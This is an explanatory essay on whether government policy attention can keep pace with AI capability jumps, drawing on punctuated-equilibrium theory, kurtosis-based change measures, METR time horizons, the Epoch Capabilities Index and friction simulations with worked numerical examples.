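# Can Policy Attention Keep Up with Jumps in AI Capability?

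## What policy attention is and what keeping up would mean

Policy attention is the share of their limited time that a government's lawmakers and officials spend on one issue, through hearings, bills, speeches and staff work. Political scientists call the process that distributes this attention agenda setting. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) defines agenda setting as the process by which a political system ranks incoming information for action and attends to some problems rather than others.

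Artificial intelligence strains that process because it advances quickly. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Writers on technology policy call this mismatch the pacing problem. Whether governments can keep up depends partly on how soon lawmakers notice and act on a change, and partly on how far the technology advances in the meantime.

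### From events to policy

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) divides the policy cycle, which runs from events in the world to public policy, into four stages. The first is social processes, which include anything that may matter to a government, whether or not officials know about it, such as droughts, migration, wars and new technologies. Political inputs are the part that officials learn about from journalists, lobbyists, voters and official statistics. Policy processes are the work that follows, such as bills, debates and questions to ministers. Outputs are the resulting decisions, chiefly statutes and budgets.

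A company training a model with a new ability is an example of a social process. If a newspaper describes the ability, or the company briefs a minister on it, it becomes a political input. A committee hearing and a draft bill belong to the policy process, and an act of parliament is an output. If the company keeps the model to itself, nothing enters the cycle, however important the ability is. A capability jump (a large rise, within a short time, in what AI systems can do) therefore needs a different name from the visible event, which is the product release, incident or disclosure that brings AI to lawmakers' notice and may come long after the jump.

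Most issues that reach a government never reach its leaders. Specialists in committees, agencies and interest groups handle thousands of issues at the same time, usually out of public view and through small adjustments. Leaders can handle far fewer. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) argues that in the United States, Congress and the president deal with high-profile issues one or a few at a time, and that major changes tend to happen when they do.

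Researchers measure attention by sorting public records into topics. In the Comparative Agendas Project, scholars from nearly 20 countries code laws, speeches, parliamentary questions and budgets under 19 major topics and more than 200 subtopics, according to Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic's *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* (2018). A topic's share of attention is its count divided by the total. If a parliament holds 1,000 hearings a year and those on AI rise from 10 to 20, AI's share goes from 1% to 2%. If the total also doubles to 2,000, the share stays at 1%. Baumgartner and colleagues use such shares, which assumes that a government has a fixed total capacity to attend to issues. They accept that this is not strictly true, and report a similar pattern when they relax the assumption.

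Fisheries are an example of a quiet topic in the European Parliament. *Exploring the Political Agenda of the European Parliament* (2016) used software to detect topics in members' speeches and found that attention to fisheries was fairly stable from 2000 until 2010, when it rose. The European Commission had opened a consultation on fisheries reform in 2009, and the results reached the parliament in April 2010. The rise followed a step in the EU's own procedure, so an increase in attention may not be a direct response to a change in the outside world.

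### Small steps and bursts

The older account of how policy changes is incrementalism, the view that governments move by small steps from whatever they did last year. The classic statement is *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), in which Lindblom imagines an administrator responsible for policy on inflation. The administrator could list every relevant value, rank them all, and compare every possible policy, including abolishing markets, which Lindblom says would take a prodigious inquiry. Or the administrator could pursue the simple goal of level prices, allow for a few other goals such as full employment, and disregard the rest for now. *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*, a University of Texas teaching page from Texas Politics, explains that officials who reason in the second way build on and tweak existing policies. Lindblom favoured this approach because it lets officials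 analyse practical options much faster.

Incrementalism fits most years in most fields, but it does little to explain the year in which a government rewrites policy for a whole field. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed that long periods of stability alternate with short periods of large change. They called this punctuated equilibrium, a term from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who had argued in 1972 that rapid evolutionary events punctuate a history of stasis. Baumgartner and Jones drew on long case histories, including nuclear power, smoking, pesticides and car safety. They found that policy can change abruptly as well as hardly change at all, that American institutions exaggerate this tendency, and that a change in an issue's public image can end the control that specialists had over it.

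American crime policy in the late 1960s followed this pattern, according to Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues. Federal involvement had been modest. Then, during a period of serious urban disorder, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans naming it the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on it all peaked together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. After 1968 the three measures diverged and the issue returned to specialists. Crime was rising at the time, but Baumgartner and colleagues give more weight to public, press and congressional attention converging, and they don't think it's possible to say which of the three was the primary cause.

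Stability can last much longer than that. Germany's citizenship law of 1913 stayed in force through the Weimar Republic, the Nazi dictatorship and the Bonn republic until the Bundestag replaced it in 1999, as Beyer and colleagues recount. The changes in between, such as new naturalisation rules in 1977 and shorter residency requirements in 1990, were small.

### Reading a change distribution

A few striking cases cannot decide between the two theories, because nobody agrees on how large a change must be before it stops being a small step. Researchers instead build a change distribution by taking the year-to-year changes for many topics and sorting them by size, regardless of when they happened. *Policy Punctuations*, an undated draft chapter on the method, defines a policy change broadly, as any change from one period to the next in a government's commitment to an objective. That commitment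 may be money, a statute, administrative capacity or attention.

Incrementalism makes a definite prediction about the shape. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, write it as

P(t) = P(t−1) + e(t)

where P(t) is this year's policy, for example a budget, P(t−1) is last year's, and e(t) is the adjustment. If many independent pressures add up to each adjustment, some pushing up and some down, the central limit theorem implies that the changes will roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Punctuated equilibrium implies a different shape, with too many tiny changes, too few moderate ones and too many huge ones.

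Researchers usually distinguish these shapes by their kurtosis. They calculate it by subtracting the mean from each change, dividing by the standard deviation, raising the result to the fourth power, and averaging over all the changes. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

Two invented sets of twenty yearly changes show how kurtosis can differ even when the mean and variance are the same. In the first set, ten changes are +1 and ten are −1. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1. Every value raised to the fourth power is 1, so the kurtosis is also 1, the lowest possible score. In the second set, eighteen changes are 0, one is +3.16 and one is −3.16. The mean is again 0. The squares of the two large values are about 10 each, so the variance is 20/20, or 1, as before. Their fourth powers are about 100 each, so the kurtosis is 200/20, or 10.

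In policy terms, the first government changes a budget line every year, alternately raising and lowering it by one unit. The second leaves the programme alone for eighteen years out of twenty, expands it drastically in one of the other two years and cuts it just as drastically in the other. Someone who needed a policy change in a particular year would be sure of a small one under the first government, but would have a one in ten chance of any change under the second.

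A weakness of kurtosis is that a few extreme values can determine it. In the example, the second set's whole score comes from two values. Kaplaner and Steinebach (2021), in *Why We Should Use the Gini Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, drew 10,000 values from a distribution with heavy tails and removed the largest ones in turn. Removing only the first three changed the kurtosis enormously. Many researchers therefore prefer L-kurtosis, which gives extreme values less weight. It uses four changes drawn at random and ordered by size, and subtracts three times the gap between the middle two from the gap between the largest and the smallest. L-kurtosis is the average of that figure over all such draws, divided by twice the average gap between two changes drawn at random. Evenly spaced changes give zero, and a few distant ones raise the score. A normal distribution scores about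 0.123.

Kaplaner and Steinebach favour the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. They apply it to the absolute size of policy changes, where it runs from 0, when every year has an equal share of the change, towards 1, when a single year has all of it.

| Measure | Ten +1, ten −1 | Eighteen 0, one +3.16, one −3.16 | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | 1 | 10 | 3 |
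| L-kurtosis | −0.25 | 0.76 | 0.123 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.90 | 0.414 |

Any of these measures can mislead when the record is short. In simulations that drew samples of about 50 from a normal distribution, L-kurtosis exceeded the true value for that distribution by more than 0.05 nearly 15% of the time. A researcher who took that margin as a sign of bursts would have found bursts where there were none. AI has been a separate topic in legislative records for only a short time, so a yearly series for it has very few points.

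A change distribution also omits the dates of the changes, and no better statistic for summarizing it would recover them. It can show that a government acts in bursts, but not whether a burst came a month or ten years after a problem appeared.

### A test for keeping up

A government's response can be dated at four stages. The first is notice, when an official body acts for the first time, such as by holding a hearing or opening an inquiry. The second is a binding decision, such as a vote, signature or order. The third is when duties come into force and companies must comply. The fourth is when an authority has the power to investigate and punish those that do not. Months or years can separate one stage from the next. The response lag is the time from a visible event to one of these stages, so a figure for it means little unless the stage is stated.

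*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI in robots and other machines, divides up the delay in a related way, separating observational lag from institutional lag. It suggests measuring reporting latency, institutional response time and coverage. Reporting latency relates to the stage of notice, and institutional response time to the stages after it. Coverage is a useful addition because a law can take effect on time and still not apply to the systems that matter.

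Keeping up depends on both the time elapsed and how far capability has moved by each stage since the event that set off the response. A two-year delay matters more when a technology changes every month than when it hardly changes. Suppose a measured ability doubles every twelve months, the first hearing takes place three months after the event, and duties come into force after thirty. By the hearing, the best systems would score about 1.2 times what they scored at the event, and by the time the duties begin, about 5.7 times. The government has kept up at the first stage but may well have fallen behind at the third. Each gap is wider when measured from the capability jump instead of the visible event.

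The size of the gap does not settle whether a rule still works, because that depends on what the rule is tied to. Some current rules impose duties according to how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers can now also improve a model's abilities by using more computing power when it runs, which may weaken these thresholds. A rule can therefore go out of date even after a short lag if progress takes a route its drafters did not expect.

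Other rules age much more slowly. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of specialists on the future of European AI governance, one expert argued that regulation does not always lag behind technology, and that its purpose is to set out the values and expectations that new technologies have to meet, "not the other way around". This argument is convincing for rules about conduct, since a ban on fraud still applies when the software used to commit it improves. It is much less convincing where lawmakers have to know what a system can do before they can decide which tests or safeguards to require, or where a regulator has to recognise a violation that was not possible a year earlier. So a response keeps up at a given stage if it still fits the systems in use on that date, and a large gap in capability is a reason to doubt that it does.

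### Why counting laws does not answer the question

It would be simpler to count AI laws and see whether the number is growing quickly, but the count could overstate how much policy is being made. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites a study by Pham and others, at the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, of 1,804 pieces of legislation on AI and automated decision systems introduced in the United States. These bills were not necessarily enacted, and a bill may show that a legislator has noticed an issue without imposing a duty on anyone. Pham and others also study how legislators copy language from bill to bill. Where they do, there may be far fewer distinct ideas than bills.

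The label "AI law" also covers very different things. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* scores policy texts separately for antitrust, safety and security, national security, industrial policy, and civil and human rights. In a simple count of AI laws, a subsidy for chip factories would add as much as a safety requirement. Some enacted provisions aren't responses to a jump in what AI systems can do, though they may be sensible. The documents in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) include a section on a National Weather Service research fellowship, which mentions AI as a possible research priority, and an act that sets up AI training for government procurement staff.

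Even when total policy attention is large, a particular danger can receive almost none. For example, the same study finds that multi-agent risks, which arise when AI agents run by different parties interact in ways nobody planned, receive little governance attention at present, although experts agree that several sectors of the economy are highly vulnerable to them.

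## How fast AI capability moves and which changes governments notice

How quickly a rule goes out of date depends on how quickly the systems it covers change, so judging whether governments keep up requires measuring the pace of AI progress. Researchers do this by giving successive AI models the same tasks or tests and comparing the best results by release date. Most current measures show that progress has sped up since 2024, but they differ on how much, and each covers only part of what AI systems do.

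### The length of tasks that models can complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California that tests advanced AI models, measures capability by task length. It hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the model would succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

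To calculate it, METR sets a human time for each task, usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks lengthen. If t equals h, the chance is one half. On the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gave METR's figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025: a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two figures make b about 0.8, and imply that GPT-5 had roughly a one in four chance on an eight-hour task.

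The time horizon of the best models has grown exponentially since 2019, and the growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Benchmarking* (Metavert) reports that METR's more recent fit for the period after 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. At 129 days, the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, and the interval corresponds to a range of about fivefold to elevenfold.

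Researchers know this growth rate much better than they know the horizon of any one model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks were unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is probably because overestimating all the human times by the same factor raises every horizon by the same factor, which leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that grew with task length would change the growth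 rate, and could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

A doubling of the time horizon is also a bigger step at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The paper found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

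METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, so they leave out most of what makes real work messy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing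 a new research direction, where success is difficult to define or takes a long time to show.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data on how AI performs at real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, Naam's benchmark-based horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The exact multiples are uncertain because Naam converted the benchmark-based horizons from a different index, but METR also expects a large gap between its tasks and ordinary jobs. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. This undermines the trend more than the gap does, though four months is a short record. If the difference persists, the doubling time describes progress on checkable tasks and overstates progress at work.

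### An index built from many tests

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale. Epoch AI combines existing results from benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) to estimate how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is. The index covers more than three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four scores per model. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Since then the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in mid-September 2026 with a score of 166, almost exactly on the trend line for top scores.

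A point on this index has no natural meaning. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that degrees Celsius do, so comparing the sizes of two improvements requires trusting the scale. The objection is serious because the same years of progress look like a straight line on Epoch's index and an exponential curve on METR's. Agreement between measures is therefore better evidence of acceleration than the slope of any one measure. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and that had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

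For the newest estimate of pace, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which was rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The multiple falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and that figure matters more to a legislature writing rules for a whole industry. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

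### Whether capability really jumps

The top score on Epoch's index has risen smoothly since September 2024. Epoch fitted its trend line to thirteen reasoning models, and none scored more than 1.7 points above it, which is about six weeks of progress at the current pace. Future models may follow the line somewhat less closely, because it was not fitted to them.

The break at the start of that period was abrupt. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set the previous best score, 130.0, in June 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September. At the earlier pace of 6 points a year, that gain would have taken about a year, or about half as long if o1-mini's true score is at the bottom of Epoch's 90% interval.

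A second step may have come in 2026 with Mythos, a new family of Anthropic models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no other change of pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times steeper. Too few models have come out since to tell how much of the rise was a step and how much was faster progress.

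A smooth index can also hide abrupt changes in individual abilities. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a success rate near 50% came largely from tasks it could do reliably and tasks it could not do at all. If 100 abilities each went from never working to always working in a single week, with those weeks spread evenly over two years, their average would rise by about one percentage point a week and never jump. But a minister responsible for guarding against one of them, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, would see it go from absent to reliable within a week.

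Some other technologies do advance in bursts. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied about 1.74 million records of electronic components, such as memory chips and voltage regulators, from two distributors' catalogues. The study did not include AI models. For each of 29 capabilities, the researchers measured the level that the top 1% of products reached each year and tracked the best level so far. They counted a rise of about 26% or more between observations as a substantial advance, and consecutive years of such rises as one episode. Of 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with a substantial advance, the first gain made up an average of 79.3% of the total improvement, compared with a third under steady growth.

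Part of that 79.3% results from the study's design, because every window had to start with a large gain, while the next two years could show any change. The researchers also chose the 29 capabilities by hand. The result about single-year episodes is more robust. It stayed between 72.4% and 82.8% when they varied the threshold for a substantial advance from about 12% to a doubling.

Under the same definition, METR's trend since 2019 would count as one long episode, because a horizon that doubles every 129 days, or even every 210, grows by more than the 26% threshold every year. AI capability as METR measures it rises continually, with occasional jumps, rather than alternating between stability and bursts as government policy does.

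M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict advances in a larger set of 204 capabilities. A model that used only each capability's past record did better than one that also used twenty facts about the products on sale and the competition between manufacturers. At least in electronics, those market facts would not have helped a government foresee technical advances.

### Capability jumps and visible events

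Public attention follows releases and news stories, which do not always coincide with unusual gains in capability. Epoch's scores show how some well-known models compared with the trend on the day each came out.

| Model | Release | Score | Trend on that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.3 | −2.6 |
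| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |

GPT-5 drew great interest without a comparable jump in capability. One reader of tdo's post expected GPT-5 to be the biggest release of the year. Its time horizon was 25% longer than that of Grok 4, the previous leader, and its index score was on the trend line. Two weeks later, ryan_greenblatt noted that progress up to that point had involved no very large jumps.

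DeepSeek-R1 became world news in January 2025, although it scored below o1, which had come out a month earlier. R1 was a jump for DeepSeek, its Chinese developer, whose previous model had scored 133.1 less than four weeks before. A government worried about which countries and companies have advanced AI had good reason to notice, even though the frontier had not moved.

The 2024 acceleration had the opposite history. OpenAI publicly released its first reasoning models in September 2024, but Epoch did not launch its index until thirteen months later, in October 2025. Epoch initially dated the acceleration to around April 2024, and later analysis tied it to the reasoning models. Anyone following the news at the time of the release could have known about the models without knowing that the trend had changed.

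A possible change at Anthropic in 2026 was even harder to see from outside. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from what it calls the July 15th models was low. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold at the time. METR published that judgement on 5 November, almost four months later, and no new product accompanied it.

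### What reaches lawmakers

The capability of the best available AI model trends upward. Releasing a weaker model does not lower it, and so far a stronger one has always arrived within months. A government that waits will therefore usually face a larger change than the one it put off. Inflation or crime, by contrast, may fall before a parliament acts, and the pressure to act may fall with it.

Much of that change happens before the public can see it. Anthropic's published estimate of its acceleration was about 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR's was higher, at about 1.9, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that developers can run a model with far more computing power than their customers can. An official who tests only public products would therefore underestimate what developers can already do, even with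 the same model.

Developers also decide how much of the evidence to publish. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. According to Brinsa, the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. OpenAI, by contrast, has published detailed data on its internal use of AI, and Naam credits Google with starting to do the same.

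Outside evaluators reduce this dependence but don't end it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. AP (2026) reported the same day that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A legislator who read that story could look up METR's conclusion and published reasoning, but would have to take much of the evidence behind them on trust.

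## How scarce attention and decision costs turn steady pressure into bursts

A legislature that has good information about a problem may still respond late, and then do a great deal at once. Jones and Baumgartner model this pattern in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*. They call the information about a problem that reaches a government in a given period a signal. Policy may not change in step with the signal because officials can attend to only a few matters at a time, and reaching a decision is costly even after they see the need for one. Jones and Baumgartner used simulations to show how each of these limits can turn a fairly even stream of information into many tiny policy changes and a few huge ones.

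The model assumes that information is plentiful. An interest group or agency that withholds information risks losing influence to a rival, so most have a reason to supply it. AI only partly fits this assumption, because developers keep much of the evidence about their newest systems to themselves. Policymakers may therefore receive too weak a signal even before any of the delays in the model begin.

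### Relying on one indicator

Officials who want to know how serious a problem is usually have several indicators of it, none of them fully reliable. According to Jones and Baumgartner, the best method is to weight each indicator by its relevance and reliability, add them up, and adjust policy in proportion to the total. They call the total an implicit index:

L(t) = w1·I1(t) + w2·I2(t) + … + wk·Ik(t) + g(t)

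L(t) is the value of the index in period t, each I is an indicator, each w is its weight, and g is a random error. A legislator who reads letters, talks to constituents and watches the news before taking a position does something similar, though few officials would write it down.

To test such an index, Jones and Baumgartner drew 10,000 random values for each of five variables. They distorted each variable with a different function (the third, fifth and seventh powers, a logarithm and an exponential) so that none followed a normal distribution. When they added the five with equal weights, the kurtosis was 2.94, close to the normal distribution's 3. When they gave the cubed variable a weight of 0.8 and the other four 0.05 each, the kurtosis rose to 5.65. Favouring any of the other variables also raised the kurtosis, by varying amounts.

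The difference arises because extreme values in one indicator rarely coincide with extreme values in the others, so an equally weighted average dilutes them. Suppose five independent indicators have the same variance and each has a kurtosis of 9. Their equally weighted average has a kurtosis of 4.2. If one indicator instead has a weight of 0.8 and the others have 0.05 each, the average has a kurtosis of 8.8, almost as high as for a single indicator.

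The result therefore also depends on the favoured indicator being uneven. Jones and Baumgartner accept that officials who relied on a single normally distributed indicator would produce roughly normally distributed changes, but they regard that as luck. A more serious limitation is that the weights in the simulation never change. In their verbal account, officials neglect an indicator for a long time and then suddenly give it great weight, which should produce larger bursts than fixed weights would. They have no theorem to prove this and say only that the simulation strongly suggests it.

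The reaction to the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq is an example of such a sudden shift. In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner describe many warnings before 2004. The Red Cross had studied abuses in several Iraqi prisons, soldiers had made reports, and relatives of military police had written to members of Congress. Most of the information had been available for months, but officials discounted it until CBS News broadcast photographs in 2004. For many days Congress and the news media then discussed little else, and they concentrated on one prison more than on the general policy for interrogating captives.

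The same thing happens between issues, since time leaders give to one problem must come from others. Van Assche (2011) explains in *When do new issues appear* that institutions tend to stay with the issues they already consider important. In *Policy Competition and Friction*, Baumgartner (2015) recalls a lobbying study in which about 20% of cases went nowhere, without even provoking opposition, because the lobbyists never got their issue onto the agenda. Baumgartner adds that a correction affecting a few people can be harder to enact than a policy affecting millions, because there is nearly always something more important to discuss.

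### What a decision costs

Jones and Baumgartner distinguish four costs of responding to a signal, which together make up friction. Cognitive costs arise when people do not know that they need to make a decision, for example because nobody in a ministry follows a particular technology. Information costs arise once they know and have to find out more. Decision costs are the bargaining and formal approvals needed to reach agreement. Transaction costs follow agreement and include making sure that everyone complies.

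If friction were a fixed cost, it would not distort policy very much. The response would be

R = βS − C

where R is the change in policy, S is the signal, β is the strength of the response to it, and C is the cost. Governments would ignore weak signals and respond to stronger ones in proportion, only a little less than they otherwise would. Jones and Baumgartner consider this unrealistic because opponents choose when to use their power to block a change. They can mobilise against a major reform, but once it looks likely to pass, some of them may join it and push for more. Friction would then fall as the signal grows. The argument is somewhat loose, since opponents often don't bother to fight minor changes at all, which should make those changes cheap.

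Jones and Baumgartner cubed the signal to represent costs that fall in this way. A signal of 0.5 then produces a response of 0.125, and a signal of 2 produces a response of 8, so a signal four times as strong has 64 times the effect. They cubed it once for cognitive costs and again for institutional costs.

| Distribution of the signal | Kurtosis of the signal | After the first cubing | After the second cubing |
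|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (all values in a range equally likely) | 1.79 | 3.70 | 9.73 |
| Normal | 2.998 | 36.30 | 977.44 |

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The exact kurtosis of a cubed normal variable is 46.2, and cubing it again raises the kurtosis to about 187,000. A sample of 10,000 gave only 977.44 for the twice-cubed variable because it contained too few of the rare, enormous values that determine the true kurtosis.

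Limited attention does not always make policy more uneven. Officials might overreact to a new problem at first and then respond less and less to further signals. When Jones and Baumgartner modeled this pattern with a square root, the kurtosis fell to 2.50, slightly below that of a normal distribution. Adding institutional costs then raised it to 7.53. Jones and Baumgartner are more confident about the effect of institutions than about that of cognition, because the American constitution generally slows decisions.

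People also resist change for reasons that have little to do with formal rules. The officials who designed a policy often still run it, and changing it may mean admitting a mistake. A proposed replacement is untested, so opponents can always warn of unintended consequences. Baumgartner also points out that people tend to fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new.

Friction held back a popular expansion of American Social Security, the federal pension programme, for about a decade. Congress made major changes to the programme in 1939, but in 1940 the programme still covered only 6% of the elderly. Over the next decade Presidents Roosevelt and Truman called for expansion, advisory commissions recommended it, and committees in both houses held hearings. Members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Expansion would also have helped to pay for the war, since contributions would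 have come in long before most pensions were due. Congress nevertheless made only two minor changes, one for merchant seamen and one for the survivors of dead veterans.

In August 1950 Truman signed a law that increased Social Security benefits by 77% and greatly expanded coverage. Real spending on the programme had grown by 3% in the previous fiscal year, then grew by 25% in the next and 37% in the one after that. Jones and Baumgartner use this case to argue that "gridlock" is an incomplete description of American government, because friction can delay change for years before a very large change passes.

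### A threshold and a backlog

Cubing a signal shows how friction can exaggerate differences, but each period in that simulation is independent of the last. In the Social Security case, demands from earlier years persisted. Jones and Baumgartner therefore built a second simulation with the political scientist James Stimson, who wrote the code. In this one, the part of a signal that gets no response joins a backlog, which adds to the pressure in later periods. The article prints the rule as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

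R(t) = βS(t) if S(t) + backlog > C

R(t) = λβS(t) otherwise

C is now a threshold. The government responds in full when the current signal and the backlog together exceed C, and only in part otherwise. The signals come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and C is in the same units. If C is 1, the government responds fully to about a third of the signals.

The parameter λ is the share of a signal that gets a response when the signal is below the threshold. If λ is 0, there is complete gridlock until the pressure exceeds C. If λ is 1, the threshold makes no difference, because the two lines of the rule become identical. The last parameter, β, multiplies every response by the same factor. If the threshold applies to the unscaled signal, β changes the size of the responses but not their kurtosis.

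A backlog can also shrink. Signals may be positive or negative, so a problem that eases in one period cancels some of the pressure from earlier ones, which Jones and Baumgartner describe as the situation blowing over. Since the signals average zero, a good deal of pressure disappears this way. If a signal kept rising, as AI capability has so far, the pressure would be much less likely to disappear.

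Jones and Baumgartner ran the simulation for a million periods with C = 3, λ = 0.4 and β = 1. They report a kurtosis of 2.998 for the signals and 370.89 for the responses. Raising the threshold increased the responses' kurtosis, while raising λ reduced it. When λ reached 1, the kurtosis fell to 3 at every threshold they tried, as the rule implies.

The kurtosis of 370.89 needs some caution. With λ = 0.4, the printed rule cannot produce a kurtosis above about 15, regardless of the backlog, because a full response is only 2.5 times as large as a partial response to the same signal. Releasing the whole backlog at once also gives a kurtosis of roughly 15, so Stimson's program must have differed from both versions. Even a kurtosis of 15 is five times that of a normal distribution, so the main conclusion does not depend on the larger number.

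A short example shows how a burst develops. It uses the same settings, starts with no backlog, and has signals of 1.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 2.0. Any unanswered pressure carries over in full to the next period.

| Period | Signal | Backlog at the start | Total pressure | Response | Backlog at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 2.10 | 0.84 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.76 | 0.70 | 1.06 |
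| 4 | 2.0 | 1.06 | 3.06 | 3.06 | 0 |

In the first period the pressure is 1.0, which is below the threshold of 3. The government responds to 40% of it, and the other 0.60 carries over. The pressure stays below the threshold for two more periods. In the fourth period a new signal of 2.0 adds to a backlog of 1.06. The total of 3.06 exceeds the threshold, so the government responds to all of it.

The signal in the fourth period is only a third stronger than the one in the second, but the response is more than three and a half times as large. If the same signal of 2.0 had come first, the response would have been 0.80. Someone who looked only at the event just before the burst would therefore overestimate its effect. The four responses add up to 5.0, the same total as the signals, so this government eventually responds in full, but just over a third of the response (1.8 of the 5.0) comes at least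 one period late.

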